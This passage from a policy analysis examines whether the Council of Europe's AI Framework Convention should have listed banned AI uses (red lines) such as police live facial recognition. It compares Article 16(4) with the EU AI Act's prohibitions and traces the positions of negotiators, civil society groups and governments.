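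Jasper Finke, who led Germany's delegation, also calls the convention a starting point, but gives a different reason for its generality. Speaking in a personal capacity in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), he said that specific rules take longer to negotiate and that the CAI had only about a year and a half. The global approach also made negotiation harder by bringing in more interests. This is a plausible reason why negotiators did not settle the exceptions to a biometrics ban, and if time was the obstacle, the gap would be easier to fill later.

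HUDERIA will not fill this gap, because it is not binding and helps governments assess a use but does not specify which uses to prohibit. Fairchild mentioned additional protocols, which could list prohibited uses. States that dislike red lines could stay in the convention without joining a protocol, so willing governments could go ahead without them. But the protocol would then not apply to the countries that Schneider most wanted to reach.

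For now, national governments, including Schneider's own, decide which uses of AI to ban. In a factsheet on red lines prepared ahead of a workshop on 27 October 2025, the Swiss justice office asks whether Switzerland should prohibit any uses of AI and names emotion recognition and social scoring as candidates (Bundesamt für Justiz, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, 2025). Both were on Schneider's 2022 list.

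The office calls this primarily a political question. In the public sector, the Swiss constitution already forbids the state to intrude on fundamental rights without a legal basis or to violate their core. The office argues that an explicit ban in ordinary law would be largely symbolic, because the legislature could lift it at any time. The constitutional rule does not apply to companies, so the legislature would have to expressly prohibit specific uses.

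The factsheet is some evidence for Schneider's approach. The Swiss office treated Article 16(4) as a reason to raise the question before it had judged any use incompatible with human rights, which the clause does not strictly require. It is more doubtful that Switzerland would support an international list. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department includes Schneider's office, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

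## The case for explicit red lines and the evidence on each side

Advocates of red lines argue that some uses of AI violate human rights however carefully a government regulates them. Their main example is mass biometric surveillance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) calls it "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" in *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), a guide for groups answering a CAHAI consultation.

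The argument is that live facial recognition has to analyse every face that passes the camera to find one wanted person, so the police in effect search thousands of people they have no reason to suspect. ECNL also objects that the technology discriminates, especially against women and people of colour. Better software could reduce that problem, but it would still scan everyone. Deleting the non-matches within seconds would not fully help either, because people who know a camera could identify them may stay away from a protest even if nobody misuses the data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy is slightly more cautious, holding that police facial recognition "often requires mass surveillance", which by definition conflicts with rights such as privacy and freedom of assembly.

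In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided on 4 July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whom the Moscow police had tracked down with facial recognition after a peaceful one-man protest. The judges found this use incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law, but they did not hold that facial recognition is always unlawful. They asked for detailed rules and strong safeguards, and for the highest level of justification where the police use facial recognition live. The claim that no safeguard could ever be enough therefore goes further than the case law.

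Advocates also object to who decides. Article 16(4) leaves the judgement to governments, whose own police forces and interior ministries want these systems. In Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), eleven organisations argued that a convention is meant to establish a common position, which countries undermine if they follow their own national laws. This objection is strongest for state surveillance, because a government has less reason to be lenient with a company that scores its customers.

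### Who asked for bans in this treaty

Civil society groups asked for bans in the convention, but they rarely asked for a complete list, and they softened their demand as the negotiations went on.

ECNL made an early request for red lines in its 2021 guide, which suggested an answer to the question of which legal gaps the Council of Europe should fill. The answer included "banning facial recognition and other indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics" that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. It also named autonomous weapons and risk assessment tools in criminal justice. The guide quoted Reclaim Your Face, a campaign for a ban in EU law rather than in a Council of Europe treaty.

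The civil society groups did not demand bans when the CAI first met in April 2022. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of the Inaugural Meeting* (2022), five organisations said that civil society would oppose any new instrument that left out national security or "dual use" systems, but they did not threaten to oppose one that lacked red lines.

Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) made the clearest demand on 28 January 2023, three weeks after the date of the draft from which Schneider had removed the list. In it, seven organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, urged the CAI to prohibit systems that pose "an unacceptable or unmitigable risk to human rights". Their two examples were inherently discriminatory uses of biometrics and uses that lead to mass surveillance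 in law enforcement or migration. ECNL did not sign in its own name, but it represented one of the signatories, the Conference of INGOs, in the CAI.

In April 2023, Global Partners Digital pointed out in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* that the new draft had no explicit prohibitions, and warned that states would end up prohibiting different things. The group still called the draft "a step in the right direction" and saw advantages in a flexible framework.

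By 4 July 2023, the eleven signatories of a joint statement were asking for "clear guidelines and criteria for prohibitions". They wanted each Party to provide for a moratorium or ban on certain applications where "considered appropriate and necessary", which is almost exactly what was already in Schneider's revised draft. According to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), they sent the statement to the CAI's chair and Secretariat.

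The open letters of early 2024 asked for a broad scope rather than a list of bans. EBU's *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024) reports that in January a coalition asked negotiators to cover the private sector as well as the public sector and to reject blanket exemptions for national security. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March and signed by dozens of organisations, made the same demands and also opposed a blanket exemption for defence. The groups may still have wanted bans, but the list had been gone for more than a year while the scope was still open, and a ban achieves little if the security services are exempt from it. Even so, the letters are poor evidence of a mass campaign for red lines in this treaty.

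Official human rights bodies took up the issue in the final week of negotiations. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called it "essential" for the convention to set clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks. The EU's data protection supervisor complained that the drafts contained neither such criteria nor any examples of prohibited uses, and the network of national human rights institutions also wanted criteria. Amnesty International named specific uses, asking in April 2024 for red lines against public facial recognition and predictive policing.

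Those last three positions appear in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national MPs. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic MP, had attended several of the CAI's plenaries. She thought Article 16(4) left "too much leeway" to governments but did not propose a list. Her committee's amendment would have required each Party to set up mechanisms for "a moratorium or ban or limitations" on uses that "are considered incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

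The change from "it considers" to "are considered" leaves open who judges a use incompatible. Ævarsdóttir took the new wording to include the Conference of the Parties as well as national authorities, and concluded that states would have to prohibit, suspend or limit any use that either found incompatible. The amendment is weaker than her explanation of it, because a state could have set up a mechanism and argued that only its own ministers could trigger it.

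She also suggested that the Conference could give examples of prohibited uses later and that national oversight bodies could propose lists. Neither idea requires changing the treaty. The Assembly adopted its opinion on the draft on 18 April 2024 (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The convention still contained the words "assess the need" when the Committee of Ministers adopted it a month later.

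### A camera in a public square

Police can park a van in a busy square and compare every passing face with a watchlist, and London's Metropolitan Police already runs operations like this.

Schneider's 2022 draft would have required a Party to ban the operation under the broader reading of its biometrics clause. The clause had no exceptions, so the ban would have applied whether the police were looking for a pickpocket or a child's kidnapper.

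Under Article 16(4), the government can decide that the van is compatible with human rights and keep using it. If it decides the van is incompatible, it has to consider a ban, but it can choose a shorter watchlist and clearer signs instead.

The EU AI Act begins with a ban and then makes exceptions. Article 5(1)(h), in the wording adopted in 2024, prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless this is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

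- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes in an annex to the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, the police may look only for specific people. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. A member state must pass a law before its police can do any of this, and it may choose to keep the ban absolute.

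The Saturday van would therefore be illegal if the police were looking for pickpockets, but it could be legal if they were looking for an abducted child or a murder suspect. The ban covers only live matching. If officers film the square and run the recording through the software the next day, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. Neither the Act nor the convention would cover an intelligence service that used the van for national security.

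The search for a missing child is the best argument against the 2022 wording. Many people who dislike facial recognition would still want the police to use it in the first hours after an abduction. Advocates of a full ban can reply that this exception defeats the purpose of the ban, because the software has to scan everyone in the square to find one child, and a city that has installed the cameras will be tempted to use them for other purposes. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring a judge's approval and limiting use to a closed list of purposes. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how strictly the courts apply them.

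### How much a list would bind

A list of red lines in the convention would have had less force than the term suggests. No international court would have enforced it, and in many countries it would have needed a national law before it bound a police officer. Its wording could also have left much to states' judgement, as the 2022 ban on social scoring did.

The main difference is that in the EU, the van is illegal until a parliament passes a law to permit it, so a government that wants to use it has to argue for it in public. Article 16(4) does not require this. A list would also make breaches easier to see, because journalists can find out whether the police scan faces in a square but may never learn whether a ministry considered the practice incompatible with human rights.

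The EU's recent experience suggests that bans can also take effect sooner than detailed duties. The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for many high-risk systems do not yet apply, and the EU postponed them in July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because those rules require much more technical work than a ministry's decision on whether to ban something.

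### The price in signatures

Schneider's argument from global reach would be a strong objection to a list of red lines if the list had driven states away. The best evidence on this comes from Hoxtell, who interviewed seven people involved in the process or familiar with it. Hoxtell's report describes a trade-off between an ambitious text and wide participation. The European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, thought participation mattered more. They could accept a less ambitious text because the AI Act would protect people in the EU whatever the convention said.

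This supports Schneider's claim that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer states, but it concerns strictness in general. In one respect, Hoxtell's account of the American position counts against the claim. The Biden administration saw the convention as a chance for democracies to agree on what governments should and should not do with AI, and its negotiators wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, which the EU refused. The Americans could not accept binding rules for private companies. A short list of bans applying to public authorities would not obviously have conflicted with that position, although the Americans also preferred high-level principles and did not want to get ahead of policymaking at home.

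Hoxtell attributes the long life of the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention to its basis in rights and principles rather than particular technologies. But the convention also requires each Party to criminalize specific acts, such as illegal access to a computer system, and the United States, Japan and Canada all ratified it. A treaty can therefore contain prohibitions and still attract countries outside Europe. The comparison with the AI convention is limited, because governments are more willing to outlaw hacking by criminals than surveillance by their own police.

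That treaty also offers a way to reduce this drawback, because it lets states make reservations to a limited number of provisions, as Global Partners Digital noted in 2023. The group preferred that the AI convention allow no reservations, but a list of bans with an opt-out would at least have made each government state publicly which bans it refused. The CAI accepted a similar arrangement for private companies.

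### Keeping a list up to date

The EU had to add to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices after about two years. An amending law adopted on 8 July 2026 added new prohibitions to Article 5, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They cover "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* states that the bans apply from 2 December 2026. Neither addition concerns facial recognition by the police.

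The EU's original list had missed a serious abuse, which supports the argument from Schneider's side that lists become outdated. But the EU repaired the gap by adding a ban, and the older prohibitions remained useful in the meantime. A missing item is also a weak objection to a list accompanied by a general clause. Schneider's 2022 draft had both, so a government could have banned a new practice without waiting for a treaty amendment.

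An overly broad ban is harder to correct, because the AI convention is much harder to amend than an EU law. Drafters could have avoided this problem by listing the bans in an annex that was easier to amend. The convention on trade in endangered species, for instance, lets a two-thirds majority change its main lists of protected species, and a country that objects can enter a reservation.

The AI Act also shows that a list of prohibited practices can work together with a duty to assess. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list needs amending, and to submit its findings to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. Article 16(4) of the convention requires an assessment but includes no list, timetable or duty to report.

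### What governments have done so far

The EU is relying on the law it already has. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which recommended joining the convention, opens with the AI Act. Member states approved joining on 21 April 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU's declaration on private companies, which Overheid.nl reproduces, also relies on the Act but adds that other EU law may contribute. The EU is the only Party to have accepted Article 16(4) so far, and it had already adopted a list of bans.

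None of the five non-European signatories had ratified by late October 2026. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration and thinks this may discourage others. The convention is not yet in force, so it has not obliged any government to carry out an assessment.

Besides the exemptions, Hoxtell warns of uneven implementation and of a "blind spot" for potentially harmful applications. The GPPi report slightly overstates the treaty's provision on bans. According to its summary, authorities "should also be allowed to impose bans or moratoria", which describes the 2023 drafts better than the final clause. Much will depend on the first states to ratify, because they will set the rules for the Conference of the Parties and decide how much governments have to disclose.

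Switzerland will be a better test than the EU because it has no AI Act to rely on. Its government set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a draft law to implement the convention. The justice office's October 2025 factsheet left open whether that law should prohibit anything.
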